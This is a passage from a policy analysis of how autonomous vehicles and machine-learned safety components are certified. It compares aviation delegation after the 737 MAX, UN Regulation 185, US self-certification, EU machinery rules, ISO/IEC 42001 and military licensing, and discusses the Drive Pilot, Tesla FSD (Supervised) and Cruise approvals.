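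Recording doubts in the safety case is the most direct answer to Leveson's criticism, because it makes the search for failure part of the document. It works only if somebody is motivated to find serious doubts. A team can appear self-critical by filling the safety case with minor doubts that it has already answered. Reviewers should therefore check who raised each doubt and whether any led to a change in the vehicle. If many doubts led to no changes, either the original design was exceptionally good or the team selected doubts that wouldn't require any.

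Monitoring in service is a stronger check than review because it doesn't rely on the safety case's assumptions. If the safety case allows one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million kilometres and the fleet has three in the first 5 million, the claim is almost certainly false, whatever the reviewers thought of the argument. At the permitted rate, three or more collisions would happen over that distance only about 1.4% of the time. But this evidence arrives after people have been hurt, so the certificate still needs a critical review before the system enters service.

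Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of safety cases with and without recorded doubts, or with internal and external reviewers, so the argument about reviewers is mostly about incentives. The Alliance wants to allow reviewers from inside the company if they are organisationally separate from the design team, since outsiders would need access to trade secrets and too few of them may be qualified. An internal reviewer probably knows the product better, but depends on the company for a salary. The Nimrod case shows that using an outside adviser doesn't guarantee a sound review either, especially if the adviser has little to lose by agreeing. The Alliance also points out that the draft GTR doesn't settle who is responsible if a reviewer approves a safety case and the vehicle later proves unsafe.

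## Who may issue a certificate

Certification involves three functions, which different organisations often perform. A public authority can permit the sale or use of a product and later withdraw that permission. Depending on the regime, the same authority, a private company or the manufacturer attests that the product conforms to a rule or standard. Anyone with the skills and access can check the evidence, for example by repeating a test or reading training records, but the result may have no legal force. A reviewer who accepts a vehicle's safety case usually has no power to allow the vehicle on the road.

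| Regime | Who permits sale or use | Who attests conformity | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft, US | FAA | Manufacturer, then the FAA or its delegates | FAA engineers and authorised employees of the manufacturer |
| Civil aircraft, EU | EASA | The manufacturer's approved design organisation | Independent checkers inside that organisation, and EASA for selected items |
| Road vehicles, 1958 Agreement | A national approval authority, with traffic law deciding on driverless use | The authority for the type, the manufacturer for each vehicle | A technical service |
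| Road vehicles, US and Canada | No federal approval; states and provinces control road use | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, and the regulator after sale |
| EU machinery with self-evolving safety functions | No public permit | Manufacturer and notified body | Notified body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody | Private certification body | Its auditors |
| US military systems | The armed service or the defence department | The same | Military test organisations |

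Whether a certification arrangement deserves trust depends on how independent the checkers are of the manufacturer, how well they understand learned components, whether they can examine the model and its data, and what happens to them if they are wrong.

### Delegation in aviation

Only the FAA can issue a type certificate in the United States, but it doesn't have enough engineers to examine every drawing and test report. Congress therefore allows it to delegate findings, the formal conclusions that a design meets a particular requirement. Large manufacturers hold an Organization Designation Authorization, under which selected employees make findings for the FAA while the company pays them.

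EASA approves the manufacturer's design organisation. Engineers in that organisation must check each demonstration of compliance independently of the colleagues who produced it. EASA then decides which items to examine itself, based on how novel, complex and critical each one is and how well the organisation has performed before. Neural networks are novel by this measure, so EASA would probably examine the first ones closely.

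The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX provide the best evidence of how delegation can fail. In an early design, MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down in both crashes, could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about it. The FAA had at first delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing, but by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine tenths.

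The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the people in that organisation.

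In a September 2020 report, the majority staff of the House transportation committee called the arrangement an inherent conflict of interest. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

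Defenders of delegation reply that nobody understands an aircraft as well as the people who designed it. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended keeping delegation. Government engineers can also give in to pressure. The House committee itself described cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

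Ending delegation would not by itself have revealed the problem with MCAS, as defenders of delegation say, because FAA engineers would still have worked from Boeing's documents, which didn't describe the stronger version. But an engineer with no interest in the delivery date might have asked what the function could now do, and representatives with less to fear might have passed on the simulator result. The inquiries are therefore stronger evidence against delegating the review of novel functions and their assumptions than against delegating routine checks.

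Congress drew a similar distinction in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and companies may not interfere with these employees' work. The agency must also review the underlying assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. For the aircraft braking system, FAA engineers would examine the assumption that a pilot reacts within three seconds, while authorised employees could check the image labels. Learned components make this division harder to maintain, because authorities have few machine-learning specialists and will be tempted to delegate the parts they understand least.

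### One country approves a vehicle for many

Under the 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations, a manufacturer applies to the approval authority of any one party, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt or Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA). A technical service, usually a testing company the authority has designated (such as one of the German TÜV firms), examines the evidence and runs the tests. If the authority grants type approval, the manufacturer can sell the vehicle in the other participating countries without further controls, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports.

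Accepting another country's approval saves manufacturers from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, but it also spreads the approving authority's mistakes. The draft of Regulation No. 185 on automated driving sets competence requirements for approval authorities. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether these also applied to authorities that only accept another country's approval, and the British representative replied that they bind only the authority that grants it, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A country with no machine-learning specialists can therefore admit the vehicle, and the vehicle's safety then depends on the specialists of the country where the manufacturer chose to seek approval. If an accepting country finds that vehicles don't conform to the approved type, it can stop their sale until the manufacturer corrects the fault.

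Manufacturers choose the authority and pay the technical service, which gives both a reason to be accommodating. Type-approval tests can also miss a great deal, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed in 2015. Their software detected laboratory test conditions and reduced emissions only then. The authorities had not examined the software, and researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring them on the road. The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, which requires member states to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations and lets the European Commission impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

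Access to data is just as important for a learned component. Suppose the manufacturer of the delivery vehicle reports 60,000 encounters with pedestrians and no failures. A technical service that receives only the report can check little more than the arithmetic. If it also receives the recordings, it can pick 300 at random and look for pedestrians whom the network missed but the report counted as detected. If it finds none, the 3/n rule shows that at most 1% of the recordings contain such a miss. A spot check like this can expose careless work, but the safety case allows a rate of only one in 20,000, which is 200 times lower. To confirm that rate, the technical service would have to review practically all the recordings.

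With access to the model itself, the technical service could run it on recordings the manufacturer has never seen, including some that show people carrying mattresses. This would be a much better use of limited time than repeating the manufacturer's tests.

Access is harder when one company develops the driving system and another builds the vehicle. In October 2026, Britain and the VCA submitted a paper on approving the driving system separately, as regulators already do with tyres and lamps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the advantages as independent audits and fewer repeated assessments. The paper also warns that the companies might withhold information from each other, that the requirements are hard to divide between them, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It proposes sharing the safety management requirements and validating the system in real vehicles.

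The people who will interpret the new rules also have a financial interest in them. The UN working party has set up a workshop on applying the rules, with the TÜV Association and OICA, the international carmakers' association, as its secretaries. Governments need the expertise of both, but the TÜV Association's members would earn money from stricter assessments, and OICA's members would have to pay for them.

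### How Regulation No. 185 becomes law

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, all in favour. The vote alone did not make the regulation law. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, according to the United Nations notice, and the six-month period for objections runs until the end of January 2027.

The regulation enters into force on the day of its adoption unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. François Guichard, the working party's secretary, told AFP that he expects it to enter into force in January 2027 and that a few manufacturers are ready to apply for approval. A country that objects isn't bound by the regulation, and one that agrees with it can still give notice that it won't apply it yet. An early approval may therefore not be valid in all 62 countries. Even where it is valid, whether a vehicle may drive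 without anybody at the wheel depends on national traffic law.

Countries outside the 1958 Agreement adopted the same technical requirements under a separate 1998 agreement, in a regulation called GTR No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists 12 parties in favour, including the United States, Canada and China, and three abstentions. The 1998 Agreement provides no mutual recognition, and a GTR has no direct legal effect on manufacturers. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into its own law. A party that can't do so has to explain why in writing.

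China is drafting a national regulation with additional and more detailed provisions. Canada's transport ministry would have to add the requirements to the country's motor vehicle safety standards, and Mondaq reports that the ministry consulted the public on this in spring 2026. The United States has so far only started a process to update its voluntary guidance. NHTSA began collecting comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept them for a year. The proposed chapters include ones on safety cases and safety management, so American manufacturers may soon have official advice on both but no legal duty to have either.

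### Self-certification in the United States and Canada

American and Canadian manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the applicable safety standards, and no federal official approves a new model before sale. NHTSA buys and tests some vehicles, and it can investigate defects, demand information and order a recall. But no federal standard defines how well an automated system must drive. The company therefore decides for itself whether the neural network is good enough, even though it certifies the brakes and seat belts against detailed tests. Some states also require a permit for driverless operation.

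An authority that has granted permission can suspend it while it investigates, whereas a recall normally comes after the regulator has built a case, which can take a long time. NHTSA began examining crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in August 2021. Tesla recalled about two million cars 28 months later, in December 2023, and the cars remained in use in the meantime. California, which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The cases are not equivalent, because one serious crash is easier to assess than a pattern across hundreds.

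The regulator also depends on the company for information. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000.

Defenders of self-certification argue that it makes the company that knows the product best responsible for it, without a government approval to use as an excuse. They also argue that it gets safety improvements to buyers sooner and lets regulators concentrate on vehicles that cause problems on the road instead of paperwork for those that don't. They can add that prior approval didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. Road death rates don't clearly show which system is safer. In recent years, annual road deaths per 100,000 people have been about 12 in the US, about 5 in Canada, and between 4 and 5 in the EU. Since Canada also self-certifies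 and has a rate close to the EU's, other causes must explain most of the American figure.

These arguments are strongest when the standard contains a test that the regulator can repeat. If a manufacturer certifies a braking distance, NHTSA can buy one car and measure it. But to check whether a network misses one pedestrian in 20,000, the regulator needs the safety case, the test data and the mileage of the fleet, because testing one car isn't enough. Self-certification could work for learned components if companies had to hand over this evidence on request, but the regulator would then need nearly the same expertise as an approval authority.

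### The British arrangement

Britain belongs to the 1958 Agreement, but under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 a vehicle will need authorisation as self-driving as well as type approval. A named company will also have to take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval, while the Act adds British rules on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use. Companies that want to carry passengers in driverless vehicles also need a permit, which requires consent from the relevant local authorities and transport bodies.

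The Act is coming into effect in stages. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists the steps up to January 2027, and Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* reports the transport department's date for the last step.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2026 | Permit scheme for passenger services in force |
| 22 May 2026 | Applications open for a pilot scheme |
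| 9 September 2026 | Consultation closes on the safety principles for authorisation |
| 7 January 2027 | Companies may market a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" only if it is officially listed or authorised |
| Second half of 2027 | Planned implementation of the Act |

Britain can therefore permit a passenger service before the full authorisation system exists. The government expects the first pilot services to carry passengers in 2026, and the results of the pilots are meant to inform the rest of the framework.

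The British design separates some powers that other countries combine. The *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* (Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, 2025) describes plans for an independent capability to investigate incidents. Independence would help because an authority that has approved a vehicle has a reason to blame something else when the vehicle crashes. The investigators would still need access to the vehicle's data and people who can interpret it.

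### Machinery and notified bodies in the EU

The delivery vehicle needs EU vehicle type approval if its manufacturer designs it for public roads. If the manufacturer designs it only for fenced depots, it will normally count as machinery under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes road vehicles, machines designed for military purposes, and aircraft to the extent that aviation law covers the same risks.

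Europe also lets manufacturers of most machines certify their own products. They assess the product, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists the exceptions, which include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Their manufacturers must involve a notified body, even if they follow a recognised standard in full. The notified body can examine the design and a specimen of the product, approve the manufacturer's quality system for design and production, or inspect every unit. For a machine with a built-in learned safety system, this requirement applies only to that system.

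The wording is unclear on whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving. A network that detects people near a robot arm acquired its behaviour through machine learning, but the behaviour doesn't change after delivery. Read literally, "self-evolving" excludes this network, and the manufacturer could assess it alone. If the term describes how the behaviour arose, the notified body has to be involved. Nearly all safety-related networks in use are frozen, so the literal reading would exempt most of them from notified-body involvement. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* also treats self-evolving systems as central to the regulation.

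The criteria for Part A favour the broader reading. A category belongs there if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both of these conditions apply to frozen networks as well as changing ones. The duty may not be permanent, because under the same criteria the Commission can move a category out of Part A once standards and methods improve.

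The EU AI Act also sets requirements for AI systems that serve as safety components. Its requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Most of the Act doesn't apply to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing rules for those sectors. EASA's proposed AI specifications are an example. An aircraft manufacturer therefore still deals with EASA and doesn't need a separate certificate under the AI Act.

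The EU's Omnibus regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

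For about 18 months before the detailed AI requirements take effect, notified bodies will assess learned safety functions against the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements. During that period, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act if they are available.

The Omnibus also clarifies in its recitals that the AI Act doesn't require a notified body for a product merely because it contains a high-risk AI system. Manufacturers may still rely on harmonised standards if the law for that product allows it. The requirement for third-party assessment of learned safety functions in machines comes from the Machinery Regulation and doesn't depend on the AI Act.

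Notified bodies have long experience with guards, hydraulics and conventional control software, but much less with training data. For products that remain in Section A, the Omnibus introduces a list of codes for types of AI technology, so that a body's designation matches what it can assess. Under certain conditions, existing bodies may assess high-risk AI for 18 months before they need a designation under the AI Act. This avoids a shortage of assessors, but it lets some begin before anyone has fully checked their competence in AI.

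### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42001

Any company can sell certificates that have no legal effect, but buyers can identify the serious certifiers by their accreditation. A national body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, accredits a certifier after examining whether it is competent and impartial. Accreditation covers only a stated kind of work, so a company accredited to audit management systems may never have tested a camera. Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers of products follow ISO/IEC 17065, and testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025.

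Manufacturers of autonomous systems increasingly advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to set policies and responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, control data and suppliers, and audit itself. ISO doesn't issue certificates itself.

Suppose a company's policy requires a safety board to review test results before a new pedestrian detector is released. The auditor can check that the board met, saw the results and recorded its reasons. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum miss rate, so the certificate would remain valid even if the board knowingly accepted a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100. It would still correctly state that the company has a managed process. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore sell vehicles that differ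 greatly in safety.

An audit of this kind still has some value. A company that doesn't track its model versions may install the wrong one, and an auditor can discover that without understanding neural networks. A Dutch paper for a UN session in October 2026 suggests adding an AI management system to vehicle regulation, alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards the system would align with, and presents the absence of product-specific AI tests as an advantage. But authorities that dropped such tests would need another source of evidence about the detector's miss rate.

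### Military systems

Armed forces usually certify their own equipment. Each US service assesses the airworthiness of its own aircraft. Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes licensing autonomous systems on the basis of evidence, with each licence limited to the missions and surroundings that the evidence covers. For example, if a proof that a supply truck stops in time assumes a dry road, the licence would exclude wet roads. Where a proof isn't feasible, the scheme could use run-time assurance or simulations that estimate the probability of failure. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, prepared the paper for the Air Force Research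 Laboratory, and the paper isn't official policy.

Tate and colleagues favour mathematical evidence partly because several licensing bodies can examine it independently. The army could then check a proof the air force had accepted, although it would still have to decide whether the proof's assumptions fit its own missions.

A military buyer can obtain the model and training data more easily than a civil regulator, because it can make them a condition of the contract. But it is less independent, since the service that wants the system also helps decide whether it is ready. The Pentagon has a separate testing office that reports to the defence secretary and Congress, but in May 2025 the secretary cut its staff by about half. Secrecy also prevents most outside experts from checking the evidence.

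### Who pays when a certificate is wrong

Manufacturers carry most of the liability for unsafe products, and an approval generally doesn't protect them. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families. It admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training. New EU product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person may get a court order for test data that a certifier never asked for, and if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court can presume that the product was defective.

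Britain's Act also makes the authorised self-driving entity, for example the manufacturer, primarily responsible for offences that the vehicle commits while driving itself, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

Certifiers risk much less. In 1973 a fire on a Varig Boeing 707 killed 123 people. The airline and victims' families sued the US government for certifying the aircraft without properly checking the lavatory's waste bin. The Supreme Court rejected the claims in 1984, ruling that the law protects an agency's decisions about how much to inspect. A regulator that spot-checked a neural network's training data and overlooked a missing weather condition could probably rely on the same protection.

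Private certifiers can be sued, but the outcome depends on what the law required them to check. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, as notified body, was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to examine the implants or make unannounced visits, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong. The court left compensation to national law. A notified body that audits only a manufacturer's account of its training data could make a similar defence, unless the rules clearly require it to examine the data.

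The military arrangement leaves the least recourse. American service members generally can't sue their government for injuries connected with their service. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, they often can't sue the manufacturer over a design defect either. The decision protects manufacturers if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about.

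## What the approvals granted so far show

Several authorities approved automated vehicles years before the UN finished its general rules in 2026. Their first approvals covered only motorway traffic jams, a single car park or part of one city at night. The Dutch approval of Tesla's driving software in 2026 covers far more roads, but a driver has to supervise the software the whole time.

### Lane keeping in traffic jams

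UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When it took effect in January 2021, it limited the speed to 60 km/h. Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021. While the system is driving, the driver may watch a film but must take over on request. The operational design domain was dense traffic on about 13,000 kilometres of German motorway, excluding roadworks and bad weather.

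The regulation normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop itself. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in that time. The system has to keep driving safely over that distance, which is much easier in a slow queue than on an open road.

The regulation is unusually exact about some crashes. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid hitting it whenever

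TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and TTC is the time to collision in seconds as the other vehicle enters the lane. The formula includes a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose Drive Pilot is travelling at 60 km/h and a car cuts in at 24 km/h. The closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the system must prevent a collision if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. A technical service can test this requirement on a track, which it cannot do for the "competent and careful human driver" standard of the 2026 rules.

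But the formula covers only one manoeuvre. The regulation applies to the behaviour of the whole car, whether a neural network or hand-written code produces it, so the approval contains no separate claim about the learned components. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt announced its decision without publishing the test reports.

In December 2024 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approved a version of Mercedes's Drive Pilot for speeds up to 95 km/h. Mercedes doesn't regularly publish the distance its customers cover with the system switched on, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the revised S-Class would come without Drive Pilot because demand was low. Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) apparently made approval possible but left too few customers willing to buy the system.

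### Vehicles without a driver

EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows type approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying passengers or goods in a predefined area, driving between fixed hubs, and automated parking. It was written for small series, which for cars means at most 1,500 of a type per year. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, assumes that the coming rules for unlimited production will also cover only specific uses and limited environments.

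A German approval from November 2022 shows how limited such an environment can be. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt allowed certain Mercedes cars to park themselves, with nobody inside, in one garage at Stuttgart airport, using sensors that Bosch had installed in the building. It acted under German law rather than the EU regulation, though the regulation also covers parking in a predefined garage.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, analyses how the EU regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. It builds on the work of Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three reasons why people can't understand an algorithm: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the technical skill, or the calculation is too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth reason, that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment, so even a regulator who fully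 understood the network's weights wouldn't know how pedestrians will react to the car.

According to Eriksson, the regulation addresses uncertainty by limiting the ODD, testing the whole vehicle in scenarios instead of examining its components, and continuing to assess it on public roads after sale. The approval process never resolves the uncertainty, so members of the public become subjects of an experiment.

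The regulation suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this limit takes 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would need almost seven years, so a manufacturer can't show this before approval.

Eriksson's conclusion is too strong for frequent failures. A few hundred well-chosen tests can reveal that a vehicle misses one pedestrian in 100, and the authority can then refuse approval. The failures that remain after approval are the rare ones, and limiting production also limits how many people they can hurt. Regulators likewise monitor new medicines after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. But pedestrians, unlike patients who agree to take a medicine, can't choose whether to be around these cars.

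### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Despite its original name, it is a driver assistance system, not an automated driving system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver may let go of the wheel, but RDW stresses that the driver remains responsible, must watch the road and must be able to take over immediately. Sensors monitor the driver's eyes and check whether the driver's hands are available. A driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings can't use the system for a while.

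Electrek (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. Some of the system's functions go beyond the existing requirements, so Tesla also needed an exemption for new technology. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says that an applicant for such an exemption must show at least an equivalent level of safety.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* (June 2026) describes the evidence. Over 18 months, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with the system had driven in Europe, and compared test cars with recent Teslas that lacked it. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW concluded that the system met the requirements, but the explanation gives no crash counts or comparison results.

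The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, challenged the approval within a week. RDW had claimed that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. ETSC's letter, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), replied that research had found no convincing evidence of a benefit beyond that of the crash avoidance systems already mandatory in the EU, such as automatic emergency braking. The letter asked nine questions, which RDW's public statements of April and June answer only in part.

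| ETSC's concern | What RDW has stated publicly |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a safety benefit | A description of the tests, without results |
| How well the car detects an inattentive driver, or one holding a phone | Monitoring is strict and continuous; no error rates |
| Safety in other EU countries | The data came from cars driven in Europe; no breakdown by country |
| Monitoring after approval | Tesla must report monthly instead of annually |
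| US investigations into red-light violations and into failures to warn when glare blinds a camera | The American and European versions aren't comparable |
| Driving at night | Tests covered a wide range of conditions; night isn't mentioned |
| Drivers who rely on the system too much after weeks of use | Warnings and a temporary lockout; no long-term study |

RDW's comparison suits the first concern because the Teslas without the system complied with European safety rules, so they should already have had the mandatory crash avoidance technology. Publishing the results would answer much of ETSC's question. Readers would also need to know who drove the test cars. Ordinary owners couldn't use the system in Europe before the approval, so trained drivers presumably supervised it, and they are probably more attentive than a commuter who has had the car for a few months.

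The distance was also short for comparing crash rates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in several US cities at 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have four or five crashes in 1.8 million kilometres. A system no safer than those drivers would still have two or fewer about one time in six. RDW may have used more frequent events, such as hard braking, but doesn't mention any in its explanation.

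According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands between the approval and June "without any relevant incidents". At the same American rate, they would have had about 60 crashes. Dutch roads are safer and the mix of roads is different, but even a tenth of that rate would give six crashes, and the chance of having none would be about one in 400. "Relevant" therefore probably excludes some crashes, perhaps those that RDW doesn't attribute to the system. Without a definition of the term, readers can't compare RDW's figure with other crash rates.

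RDW also weakened its safety claim. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because of its driver monitoring. In June it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to what the exemption requires.

Before RDW published the June explanation, Reuters reported that Tesla gave European authorities misleading safety statistics. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that one could question Tesla's statistics, but that the approval was based on RDW's own "independently verified testing" (Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*). RDW says it used Tesla's data as well as its own. Both statements can be true if the disputed statistics were different from the European data RDW checked.

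Tesla bases its public case on the scale of its data. Its announcement said the system was trained on billions of kilometres of real driving, and its website compares the American version with a national collision rate that Tesla estimates from US government data. If the two versions aren't comparable, as RDW maintains, Europeans can learn little from these American results. For the same reason, failures in America may not occur in Europe, though the glare problem is hard to dismiss if the cars use the same cameras.

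Other authorities objected to specific functions. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes a Swedish official who was "quite surprised" that the system could exceed the speed limit, and a Finnish one who questioned hands-free driving on icy roads. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that Tesla has since asked to reduce the margin by which the system can exceed the limit, and that RDW approved the change in November. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest setting falls from 75 to 55 km/h, which cuts the braking distance almost in half. Officials in other countries had thus noticed a hazard that RDW had accepted, and they didn't need the confidential test data to do so because any user could see the speed setting.

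Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, but not all of them have repeated the assessment. Belgium used RDW's test data and added a shortened test phase to examine the differences (electrive's *Tesla secures first European approval for ‘FSD (Supervised)’ driver assistance system* (2026)).

At the start of December 2026, Tesla's driver-assistance system had no EU-wide approval. A vote by the member states was possible on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister supports approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), while France has refused to authorise the system in its current form. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further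 safety changes first (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). If the system is rejected, the Netherlands' own approval would expire six months later, and the countries that had relied on it would have to withdraw theirs, according to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie.

RDW says it withholds details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, report that Tesla pushed for this secrecy. Monitoring data is also restricted. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* points out that national authorities can see reports of system failures and near-collisions, but independent researchers and the public cannot. Protecting trade secrets hardly justifies withholding crash counts, though it may justify withholding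 the software's design.

### What Cruise did not tell California

California widened the ODD of Cruise's robotaxis in steps. In September 2021 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permitted driverless service in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 another state agency allowed paid rides throughout the city at all hours. Just over a week later, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

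A crash on 2 October 2023 ended Cruise's service. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed it the next day ended at the first stop, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to show the full video, but poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

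Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles. Even at the higher rate, such a crash had only about a 40% chance of occurring over that distance, so ordinary road testing before the permit would probably have missed the defect. The DMV had to rely on incident reports to find it, and Cruise left out the most important fact. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

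### An uncertain first in aviation

It is less clear whether any authority has certified a neural network with a safety role on an aircraft. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* repeats this forecast but doesn't say whether the system was certified. The description fits PilotEye, which the American avionics company Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean developed to find other aircraft in camera images, but CAPA doesn't name the system.

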